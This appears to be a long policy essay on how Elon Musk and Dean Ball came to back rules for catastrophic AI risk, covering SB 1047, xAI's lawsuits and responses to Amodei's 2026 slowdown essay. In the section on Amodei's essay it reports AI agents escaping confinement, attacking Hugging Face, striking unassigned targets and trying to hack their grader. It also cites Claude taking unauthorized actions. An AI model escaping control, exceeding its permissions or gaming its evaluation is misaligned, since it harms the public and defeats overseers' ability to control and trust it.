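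Musk's best-known public calls for AI regulation date back to October 2014, when he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He said he was increasingly inclined to want national or international regulatory oversight, and compared building AI to "summoning the demon". The following year he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million. In 2017 he told America's state governors that AI was a rare case in which government should regulate before harm occurred. In 2020 he wrote that all organisations developing advanced AI should be regulated, including his own company, Tesla. In 2023 he signed the pause letter, and a few months later he launched xAI.

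"Over 20 years" therefore looks like an exaggeration, unless he was counting private conversations. But he had warned publicly for ten years, which rules out the idea that he discovered the danger of AI only once he had a rival to OpenAI. His founding of xAI is harder to reconcile with those warnings. He may have thought that a safer lab had to compete at the frontier, as other lab founders have argued, or the danger may never have mattered much to him compared with the chance to build AI.

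Musk's long record of calling for AI regulation makes his endorsement seem more sincere but less surprising. He presented it as consistent with what he had always wanted, so readers who believed him had little to learn from his support for this bill. But it was new for him to back a specific bill that covered his own company, which Altman had not done.

### Was he one of theirs?

The press treated Musk as an unlikely supporter. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'*, wrote that he had "unexpectedly" come out for the bill. Intelligize's *Consensus Yet to Form on California's Approach to AI Regulation* called him the bill's "one surprising advocate" and said he usually uses such opportunities to troll the establishment.

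Musk did not call himself a libertarian. In 2018 he posted that he was a registered independent and politically moderate. He endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, within about an hour of a gunman shooting at Trump. Three days later he said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, and blamed a new California law about gender identity in schools. On 12 August, in a live conversation with Trump on X, he described himself as historically a moderate Democrat and proposed a commission on government efficiency.

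In August 2024 Musk was an ally of the small-government right and an open critic of California's government, though he had once been a Democrat and had long made an exception for AI. Conservative voters had good reason to count him as one of their own. A libertarian economist had less reason to, and a venture capitalist who had followed AI since 2014 would have known about the exception. Alexander thought the politics were what mattered. He wrote that the bill's opponents wanted to present it as the work of nanny-state Democrats, and that Musk's "impeccable credentials for being pro-progress and anti-nanny-state-Democrats" made him "the perfect person" to rebut the charge.

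### The interest question

Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, noted that the bill would probably affect Musk personally. xAI had just opened a computing cluster in Memphis, and companies that build clusters of that size intend to train models near or above the bill's threshold. The penalties grew with the cost of training. Musk also broke with investors and political allies he depended on, and he expected to upset them. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in xAI that spring, and the firm's founders had endorsed Trump in the same week as Musk.

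Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that safety testing would add less than 1% to the cost of training a next-generation model. A California State Assembly analysis concluded that the requirements were not onerous. Both came from people sympathetic to the bill, and neither includes the risk of a lawsuit. If they are roughly right, the bill would have cost xAI little, so Musk gave up little by endorsing it and could not have done his rivals much harm.

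Musk's critics could point to a motive for his endorsement. His company xAI was a year old and behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so it stood to gain from anything that slowed them. Musk had also co-founded OpenAI in 2015, fallen out with Altman and sued the company twice. SB 1047 would have let OpenAI's employees take their concerns to the attorney general, which would have suited Musk while he was accusing the company in court of betraying its mission.

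CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news feed, collected some of the replies to Musk's post. Ari Paul, founder of the investment firm BlockTower Capital, suspected that Musk had built his data centre first and then endorsed regulation to gain a competitive edge. Bindu Reddy, who runs Abacus.AI, asked why he would hurt xAI's prospects. Einar Vollset of the venture fund TinySeed objected that the bill could stop open-source models, an argument that does not depend on Musk's motives. Paul assumed the endorsement served xAI and Reddy assumed it harmed the company, and it persuaded neither of them.

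The text of SB 1047 does not support Paul's version. The bill did not require a permit to build a data centre, so xAI could not have escaped one by building early. Its duties began before a developer trained a covered model and continued for as long as the model was in use, regardless of when the developer had bought its chips. The bill also lacked the features that Yandle would look for, since it held newcomers and established developers to the same terms and did not prescribe any technology that Musk owned. If anything, fixed compliance costs would have weighed more on xAI, which had less revenue to spread them over.

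The catch-up theory is better. A rule that makes every frontier developer stop and test will shrink the leader's lead, even though it applies equally to the follower. But the effect is small if testing takes little time or money, and it disappears once the follower reaches the frontier, which Musk was spending billions to do. Critics who said the bill would devastate AI development also had to explain why Musk would support a bill that would devastate his own company. They could say that he was reckless, or that he expected to win in court or compete from Texas. I put more weight on a simpler explanation, that he found the bill tolerable, disliked OpenAI, and had worried about AI for a decade.

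Musk's connection to one of the bill's sponsors is a better reason to discount his post than any financial motive. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was also xAI's safety adviser, and an affiliate of his center co-sponsored the bill. Alexander guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. If he did, the endorsement should carry little extra weight with anyone who had already considered the center's view. According to Alexander, Hendrycks gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics called it a conflict of interest, so his finances don't support a charge of profiteering.

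Readers who dismissed Musk's endorsement because he owned xAI had the same kind of reason to dismiss Li's opposition to the bill. Her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its backers. The socialist magazine Jacobin complained, in a passage that Alexander quoted, that neither her Fortune article nor the letter from members of Congress that cited it mentioned this.

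### From the Assembly to the veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. Ghaffary reported the vote that evening as 41 to 9, Alexander gives 49 to 15, and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 in favour. The counts probably differ because Assembly members can add their votes after the roll call. The Senate approved the amended version the next day, 29 to 9.

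The bill passed two days after Musk endorsed it, but it had been heading for passage since spring. According to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024), the Senate had passed the earlier version 32 to 1, and Democrats held large majorities in both houses. Opposition in the Senate rose from one vote before Musk's post to nine after it. This is a crude comparison, and it doesn't show that Musk did any harm, because Pelosi, OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce had all come out against the bill in the meantime. The increase does make it hard to argue that he won senators over.

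If Musk's endorsement swayed any legislators, they were most likely Republicans. FastDemocracy lists Republicans Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis among the Assembly members in favour, but neither appears to have credited Musk. No legislator, investor or libertarian writer seems to have said publicly that he changed their mind about the bill.

If traders on prediction markets thought the endorsement mattered, they would have raised the odds of passage. Struct, a site that tracks such trades, lists 519 traders and $554,000 in volume for Polymarket's contract on whether SB 1047 would become law, but the trades it lists come from the end, when a share in "No" cost about 99.9 cents. On Manifold, a play-money market, *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047* at one point before the governor decided stood at 77% for a veto and 17% for a signature. In an undated forum thread, *Why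 do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, commenters argued about how much influence Pelosi had.

Even a full price history for 26 August would be hard to interpret. GovTech's *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters* reported that Breed sent her letter opposing the bill late that day, so traders received good and bad news within hours. A price also measures what traders expect politicians to do, so it could have jumped without any free-market reader thinking better of the bill.

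Governor Gavin Newsom said on 17 September that he had not decided, according to *California's AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024). He vetoed the bill on 29 September, giving two main reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He argued first that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous. His second reason was that the bill ignored how people used a system and applied the same strict standards to basic functions as to high-risk ones. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

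Newsom vetoed the bill, as its free-market opponents wanted, but for reasons that few of them shared. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve." Taken at face value, his first objection calls for regulating more models, whereas Andreessen Horowitz had spent the year warning about the effects on small developers. Alexander doubted that Newsom or anyone else held the opinion expressed in the veto message. He pointed to lobbying by Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. His sources were anonymous supporters of the bill, so this is only a plausible suspicion. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that Newsom proposed a task force to write better rules and chose Li to lead it.

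Newsom's veto message does not mention Musk. A mention was unlikely, since Musk was working for the other party in an election five weeks away.

### Whom the endorsement could reach

Democratic legislators had the votes but the least reason to listen to Musk. Most already supported the bill. Those who wavered were weighing Pelosi's opposition, and a post from Trump's most famous new supporter was unlikely to outweigh it. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported that Lofgren, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, had argued that other AI bills had "a firmer evidentiary basis". Musk's two-sentence post offered no evidence to answer that objection.

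On the left, Current Affairs' *Surely AI Safety Legislation Is A No-Brainer* repeated Jacobin's description of Musk, Jane Fonda and the labour unions as "strange bedfellows", then argued for the bill as a defence against Silicon Valley libertarianism.

Musk's endorsement had a better chance of persuading his own followers. Many of them shared his distrust of California's government, had heard little about SB 1047, and would not have read a paper by Bengio. If support from an unlikely messenger works on anyone, it should work on them. But ordinary voters were not the obstacle to the governor signing the bill. According to Alexander, after opponents published a poll with a loaded question, people from both sides agreed on a neutral wording, and Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with strong support among Republicans too. Brice reported that a YouGov poll that month found nearly 80%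 support among voters nationally. The gap between those figures suggests that the results depended heavily on the question. No published poll appears to have tested whether Musk's name raised or lowered support, and Intelligize's writer could not guess which.

Free-market investors had influence that voters lacked, through lobbyists and friendships with the governor. They were also the audience best able to discount Musk's endorsement, because they knew about xAI, the lawsuits and his history of alarm. Most of them objected to the bill on grounds he didn't address, such as its effect on open-source models or on start-ups that might one day cross the threshold. Musk was one of the few people who would have had to carry out the bill's duties, so a detailed argument that xAI could live with them might have mattered to these investors, but he didn't give one. Ghaffary reported that two days after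 the endorsement, Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in a company Musk founded, still had registered lobbyists working against the bill.

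## Elon Musk's warnings and endorsements in 2025 and 2026

Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Musk's company xAI never had to comply with the bill he had endorsed. Over the next two years, xAI accepted part of a European code for AI developers and went to court against state laws in California and Colorado. In September 2026, Musk publicly agreed with a rival who wanted the whole industry to slow down.

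By then small-government voters had more reason to see him as one of their own. In early 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's campaign to cut federal jobs and spending. He and Trump quarrelled in public that June, but over a spending bill that Musk thought was too expensive, which is a small-government complaint.

### The rules xAI accepted and the rules it fought

On 31 July 2025, xAI announced that it would sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Thirteen independent experts drew up the code to help companies comply with the AI Act, which puts legal duties on providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every such provider, while the safety and security chapter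 is for providers of the most advanced models, as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* explained. In its statement, which LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs EU AI Act’s Code of Practice on Safety* covered at more length, xAI called other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions overbroad.

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories of the whole code. It notes that xAI must find other ways to show that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list, so an American AI company could decline to sign even one chapter.

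The safety chapter is the closest thing in the code to frontier AI rules, so xAI's decision to sign only that chapter roughly matched the exception Musk had always made to his free-market politics. The company gave up little by signing, because the Act's duties for the most advanced models apply to it either way, and signatories get more legal certainty.

In the United States, xAI sued to block a California law, AB 2013, which since 1 January 2026 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI systems (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). xAI filed the suit in federal court three days before the law took effect, and in its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In early March the court refused to suspend the law while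 the case continued, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown that it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed.

On 9 April 2026 xAI also sued Colorado over SB 24-205, a law against discrimination by AI systems. The company argues that the law is unconstitutional because it compels speech, burdens commerce between states, is too vague, and denies equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) reported that the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side on 24 April. Three days later the court granted a joint request from xAI and the state to suspend enforcement, according to Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*. HR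 Dive (2026) reported that xAI would take its next step within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or a new law.

Colorado's own leaders had doubts about the law. xAI said in its complaint (Law360, 2026) that the governor had asked legislators in May 2025 to delay the law until January 2027, and that Attorney General Weiser, whom it was suing, had joined the request.

Neither law concerns catastrophic risk, so the suits don't contradict Musk's support for SB 1047. A free-market reader could even take them as proof that he still distrusts regulation, which would make his exception for catastrophe more informative. But the same reader could notice that xAI signed the rules that burdened it little and fought the ones that would expose its data or make it easier to sue. To tell which reading is right, we would need to see how xAI responded to a catastrophic-risk rule that burdened it heavily,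 and none of the three did.

xAI also published its own risk management framework in 2025, having promised at the Seoul AI summit the year before to write one. A company drafts such a document for itself and can change it later, so it is weaker evidence than a signature on somebody else's text.

### The "Terminator outcome"

Musk repeated his warnings under oath in 2026, at the trial of his suit accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*, he testified that he feared a "Terminator outcome" in which AI could "kill us all". He has also put the chance that AI kills all humans at 10% to 20%, though the site does not report that figure as part of his testimony.

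The oath adds little to Musk's credibility, because no prosecutor could show that a fear about the future was false. He was also the plaintiff, and the more dangerous AI seemed, the worse OpenAI looked for dropping its mission of building it for the public good. His warnings are more credible because he had been saying much the same since 2014, before OpenAI existed.

Musk lost the case in May. In July he spoke to The Economist about setting aside his personal differences with Altman. The trial had given him a reason to talk up the danger of AI, but by September that reason was mostly gone.

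### Amodei's essay and Musk's reply

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their confined environment, reached the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought the attack showed what a more capable group of agents could do if it behaved as badly.

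Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". They had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it.

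He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside testers such as METR the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, including during training, and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected parts of this to need government support because of legal obstacles.
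3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, paying close attention to whether anyone could verify it.

Training would continue under this plan, but companies would have to take enough time to make their models safe. Amodei also limited the slowdown to the size of the American lead over China.

According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and about an hour later Musk quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. Some coverage, including ABC Color's *Elon Musk coincide con sus rivales Anthropic y OpenAI* (2026), described Musk as joining Altman, but by Berkowitz's timings Musk posted before both Altman and Hassabis.

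Berkowitz's statement that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown overlooks the 2023 pause letter, which Musk signed, but it fits the summer of 2026. According to AFP's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026), Anthropic called in June for slowing or suspending development, and Altman said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 frontier lab employees who signed a July letter about being able to control the pace of frontier AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

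### How much Musk agreed to

Musk's three-word endorsement of Amodei's 3,800-word essay doesn't show which parts he thought were right. Amodei wrote that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Musk had signed the letter that Amodei was dismissing. He may have changed his mind about 2023, or agreed with Amodei's conclusion without caring much how Amodei reached it.

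Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public. If this one outlet's paraphrase is accurate, he had given up most of what he had just endorsed, because Amodei wanted to slow the work inside the labs. Withholding OpenAI's agents from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened while the company was testing them internally.

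ABC Color noted that Musk, unlike Altman, did not expressly promise to admit outside evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that he had backed Amodei's argument without outlining a policy.

### Sacks, Trump and the White House accord

David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, answered late that Saturday night. He had distrusted Amodei for more than a year. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, traces his distrust to a May 2025 podcast, where he said there was "an agenda here that people should be concerned about". He also granted that losing control of a superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but saw no evidence to justify the level of alarm. By October 2025 he was accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture". In August 2026 he called a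 plan for federal testing of models before release a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

In his reply to the essay, which Townhall reprinted in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks added an economic argument to the charge that the companies' motives were not purely altruistic. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly on the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. Slowing down would also serve their own interests, he wrote, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers preferred predictable models. He questioned METR's independence, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and objected to its evaluators policing competitors that were not at the frontier. If the companies refused to slow down without new regulation,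 he wrote, everyone would know it was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

The liability argument is the strongest part of this. If the law already punishes a company for the harm its models do, a new agency may add only delay. But liability deters less when the damage exceeds what a company can pay, or when a court can't trace it to one model, and Amodei was describing damage of that kind. Liability can't deter human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. So a libertarian who accepts that damage on that scale is possible has a libertarian reason to want something besides the courts.

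Townhall's conservative columnist agreed with Sacks and called the push for regulation "a textbook case of regulatory capture". Some people who wanted more regulation were also suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should police itself. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubted that spending billions on ever-larger models was the best sales pitch. *Reason* and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published their own responses that month.

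The most prominent reply from free-market readers came from Sacks, who addressed Amodei and Altman but left out Musk, the one endorser with real standing among that audience. Musk was harder to answer, since he belonged to no duopoly and had worked for Trump. If anything, his company was one of the competitors that Sacks wanted to protect from the evaluators. But Sacks had no need to explain Musk's agreement, because Musk had offered no argument or proposal with it.

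Trump rejected the idea within days. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, reports that Trump first said, while in Ireland, that it would give China an advantage. On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Three days later, Grech complained that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that Altman did respond indirectly, by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Musk does not appear to have responded.

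On 29 September xAI joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, but it commits xAI to more than Musk's post did, and he could sign it without opposing the president. Outside auditors are probably a weaker check than Amodei's evaluators, who would have desks, badges and company laptops, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

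### Compared with 2024

| | SB 1047, August 2024 | EU safety chapter, July 2025 | "Dario is right", September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he or xAI backed | A bill with a fixed text | One chapter of a voluntary code | A rival's essay |
| Effect on xAI | Legal duties once it trained a covered model | A way of meeting duties it already had | None |
| Price of ignoring it | Up to 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for later violations | Loss of some legal certainty | None |
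| Who disliked it | Investors and political allies | Few people in his own camp | Trump |

Grech described the 2026 post as "three words that cost Elon Musk nothing", which is nearly right. Musk risked annoying the president and praised a man with whom he had often disagreed in public, but he did not challenge Trump's harshest remarks two days later. By contrast, in 2024 he backed a specific bill that his own investors were lobbying against, and said beforehand that doing so would upset people.

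International Business Times reported that Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data-centre capacity in 2026. This could have made him friendlier to Amodei, but it could also have given him a reason to oppose a slowdown, since Anthropic might then need less computing capacity.

### Sincerity, or a laggard's interest

The laggard reading is stronger for 2026 than for 2024. Sacks and Alberto both thought Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled away from everyone else. If AI now helps build its successors, the leaders' advantage could compound, and a company in xAI's position would gain more from delay than it would have in 2024.

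But how much xAI would gain depends on the design of the slowdown. Suppose xAI is a year behind. If every company must limit its progress to the same rate, xAI stays a year behind for as long as the limit lasts. If companies must instead stop for six months of safety work when their models reach a dangerous level of capability, the leaders stop first and xAI closes half the gap before it reaches that level. Amodei's second step calls for limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress", which could mean either design, and he hoped to preserve the developers' commercial advantage. The laggard reading therefore holds only if Musk expected the design to favour xAI or had not thought much about the design.

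The timing also fits this explanation poorly. xAI was already behind in June and July, when other people were calling for a slowdown and Musk kept out of it. He had about as much to gain from a delay then as he did in September. By September, however, independent investigators had published the details of the Hugging Face attack, and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned days before the essay and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Those events could have moved a man who had worried about AI since 2014, but they also made agreement more popular, so they don't settle the question.

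The conduct of Musk's company, xAI, is better evidence than his timing. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that by the start of September both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training, though neither had stopped training altogether. xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* described the principles as a minimum that Amodei wanted any effective law to meet. As of December 2026, Musk does not appear to have endorsed the principles, and xAI does not appear to have announced a training pause or a commitment to embedded evaluators.

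A rough calculation, with illustrative figures like those in the earlier table, shows how much this silence matters. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that Musk would or would not make real sacrifices to slow AI down. If he would, he might post "Dario is right" 80% of the time. If he wouldn't, he might still post it 60% of the time, since posting requires no sacrifice. The post alone raises the listener's estimate that he would make sacrifices from 50% to about 57%. Now suppose that a willing Musk would follow the post with a promise to admit evaluators half the time, and an unwilling Musk only a tenth of the time. If he posts without making that promise, the estimate falls to about 43%, below the initial 50%.

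Musk has said for twelve years that AI is dangerous, so he probably believes it, and the laggard theory explains less than his critics might think. But free-market listeners who wanted to know whether he would accept limits on his own company learned more from the August 2024 post.

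## Dean Ball's move from opposing SB 1047 to backing catastrophic-risk rules

Unlike Musk, Dean Ball, a policy writer with a newsletter called Hyperdimensional, has explained at length which limits on AI he would accept. He attacked SB 1047 from the week it appeared, supported a narrower California bill in 2025, and in 2026 told fellow libertarians that they should want the state to have a defined role in preventing AI catastrophes. He had no AI company's interests to protect until he joined OpenAI in July 2026.

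### One of their own

Ball fits the tech-libertarian label better than Musk or any of the well-known signers of 2023, except perhaps Buterin. He began writing about AI at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and the biography on his website lists later positions at the Heritage Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation, both think tanks on the right. He spent five months of 2025 in the White House as the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. "I am, in most ways that matter for policy, a libertarian," he has written, adding that grown-up libertarians tend to say "classical liberal". He also calls himself a conservative, and thinks his libertarian and conservative sides can't be reconciled.

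Free-market writers promoted Dean Ball's work before he backed any AI rule. The economist Tyler Cowen published Ball's objections to SB 1047 in April 2024. The newsletter From the New World, which attributed the bill to "Doomer influence", recommended "Dean Ball's excellent article" for a list of the amendments.

### What he had against SB 1047

In Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), Ball said he thought Wiener had written SB 1047 to satisfy a small group who believed that widespread AI threatened humanity's existence. The bill referred to models that commit crimes on their own, or whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) "escape" from data centres, which Ball called "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law".

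Ball's practical objection was that nobody can guarantee what people will do with a general-purpose tool. The bill at that time required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability. Ball asked whether using GPT-4 to write a phishing email to a city's wastewater plant would count, and thought it quite possibly would. He doubted that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had risked jail over what customers did with their computers. He also expected that requiring developers to monitor users and cut them off would make open-source releases at the frontier nearly impossible.

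Ball later called the August 2024 amendments, which removed the perjury clause, productive and said he had ended up only moderately opposed to the bill. He still thought its liability provisions were premature, disliked its threshold based on computing power, and was less sure than its supporters about what exactly the catastrophic risks were. After the veto, he called SB 1047 "a sweeping bill … biting off more than it could chew" in an essay that the Alexander Hamilton Institute summarised, and warned that AI regulation might become just another left-wing cause.

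Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, asked in frustration why writers who accept that AI could kill thousands of people keep opposing the bills aimed at that danger. Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein had complained of vague terms and under-resourced state enforcers, and had asked Congress to override state AI laws. Salib, who is himself generally sceptical of AI regulation, replied that such complaints would defeat almost any law and that Congress was offering no alternative.

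### The argument of "Before Leviathan Wakes"

Ball set out his mature position in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, which he wrote for Hyperdimensional in the spring of 2026. He begins by rejecting pauses and bans on AI development, rules against misinformation, taxes meant to protect jobs from AI, and laws on algorithmic discrimination, addiction and pricing. He would also repeal whole areas of existing law.

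The one exception is "the management of potential catastrophic risks from AI by the state". Ball defines catastrophic risks more narrowly than most people in the debate, as extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing advanced AI. He leaves out any AI that wants to kill or enslave humanity. He has four reasons for the exception.

Ball's simplest argument for catastrophic-risk rules is that large-scale death and destruction are bad. He also holds that national defence is a central reason for having a state, so anyone who accepts a state has accepted that preventing mass destruction is part of its job. This second argument should appeal to libertarians who want a minimal state, but it doesn't apply to anarchists.

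His economic reason is that AI could cause more damage than any company could pay for. Suppose someone uses an Anthropic model to carry out a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. Victims who sued the company into bankruptcy would recover at most 16 cents on the dollar and bear the other $4.2 trillion themselves.

If the chance of such an attack were, for example, 1% a year, a precaution that removed the risk would be worth up to $50 billion a year to society (1% of $5 trillion). It would be worth at most $8 billion a year to the company's owners, who can't lose more than the company's value. If the precaution cost $20 billion a year, the owners would lose money by taking it, even though society would benefit. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

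Ball overstates the case when he concludes that a company has "little incentive" to prevent such harms if prevention is costly, because $8 billion a year is a lot of money and managers dread bankruptcy. But the incentive does stop growing once the damage exceeds the company's value, so its owners would fear a $5 trillion attack no more than a $1 trillion one. Larger fines would not help, since nobody can collect them from an insolvent company. The figures show how large the gap in David Sacks's liability argument could be.

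Ball's last reason, which he thinks may be the most important, is that the state will certainly get involved once AI models can serve as weapons. He fears its security agencies will try to keep the best models for themselves. He calls this "the ultimate dystopia" because it would give the government an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the technology. Most libertarians who share this fear, he writes, have responded by denying that catastrophic risks exist, which at best buys a little time. He wants them to "own the issue" and define the state's role narrowly before someone else defines it broadly.

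This argument can persuade even libertarians who think the danger is exaggerated, because it only requires that officials believe the danger is real. A libertarian could therefore accept a rule for this reason without becoming more worried about AI-assisted weapons.

### Cowen's "perpetual interference"

Ball borrowed his summary from Cowen, who wants "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that are somewhat useful for safety and give governments some control and "the feeling of control, but not too much control". Ball wrote that he could not say it any better.

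Cowen assumes that governments will interfere and asks which kind of interference a free economy could live with for a long time. He is unusually frank in mentioning the *feeling* of control, which makes satisfying officials part of the purpose. An economist who distrusts regulators could object that a body designed to reassure officials will come under pressure to give them real power, and that a permanent body gives Yandle's bootleggers a permanent target. Ball had made a similar point in 2025, when he warned that "regulation invites path dependency".

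In 2026 Cowen also joined the left-wing economists Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz in signing a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, bringing great wealth and large-scale job losses. A Cato Institute podcast discussed the statement. Its claims are economic, so his signature shouldn't count as an endorsement of warnings about catastrophe.

### Private bodies between the state and the labs

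Ball briefly summarizes his position as support for private institutions that would mediate between the state and the frontier labs. He had described the idea more fully in a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit with a podcast. According to Wiblin's published summary, the government would charter and audit private verification bodies, which would supervise AI companies much as examiners supervise banks. Bank examiners issue "matters requiring attention", a list of problems for the bank to fix, but don't approve each product before the bank sells it.

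In the usual version of this proposal, companies choose whether to take part. Those that pass gain a better reputation and sometimes a safe harbour, which protects them from certain lawsuits. Ball has separately proposed using companies' spending on research and development to decide which of them a rule covers. This spending is tax-deductible, so companies track it carefully and have no reason to understate it. The table compares this with SB 1047 and with SB 53, the 2025 California bill that Ball supported and Newsom signed.

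| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Ball's private bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's view | Opposed | Supported | His own preference |
| How it picks out developers | Computing power and cost of training | Still uses computing power | Research spending |
| Main demand | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Be open about safety practices | Satisfy a licensed private verifier |
| Main pressure to comply | Lawsuits by the attorney general | Publicity, with no special liability for catastrophes | Loss of certification and its benefits |

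SB 1047 would also have required outside audits, but only to check compliance with duties that the state enforced in court. Ball's private verifiers would do most of the supervising themselves. He distrusts a single AI regulator because he expects professions that fear for their jobs to capture it. He argues that therapists and screenwriters have already won rules that limit AI in their work, and that such groups would use a powerful agency to protect themselves long before it prevented a catastrophe.

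### What changed his mind

Ball's alarm at the Department of War's treatment of Anthropic does not explain his change of position, because he had already supported SB 53 by September 2025, months before the dispute became public. In early 2026 Anthropic and the department, which the Trump administration had renamed from the Defense Department, fell out over a contract. Anthropic would not let the department use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that kill without human involvement. Ball told Persuasion that the department could simply have cancelled the contract, but that it also designated Claude a supply chain risk, which barred military contractors from using it to some still unclear extent.

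In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball attributed the change partly to OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason through a problem before answering. It came out within about a month of the last amendments to SB 1047. After trying it, he concluded that superhuman mathematics, and perhaps superhuman coding, were well within sight. He also credited "mutual understanding" with the people behind SB 1047, which he said developed partly for reasons unrelated to the models.

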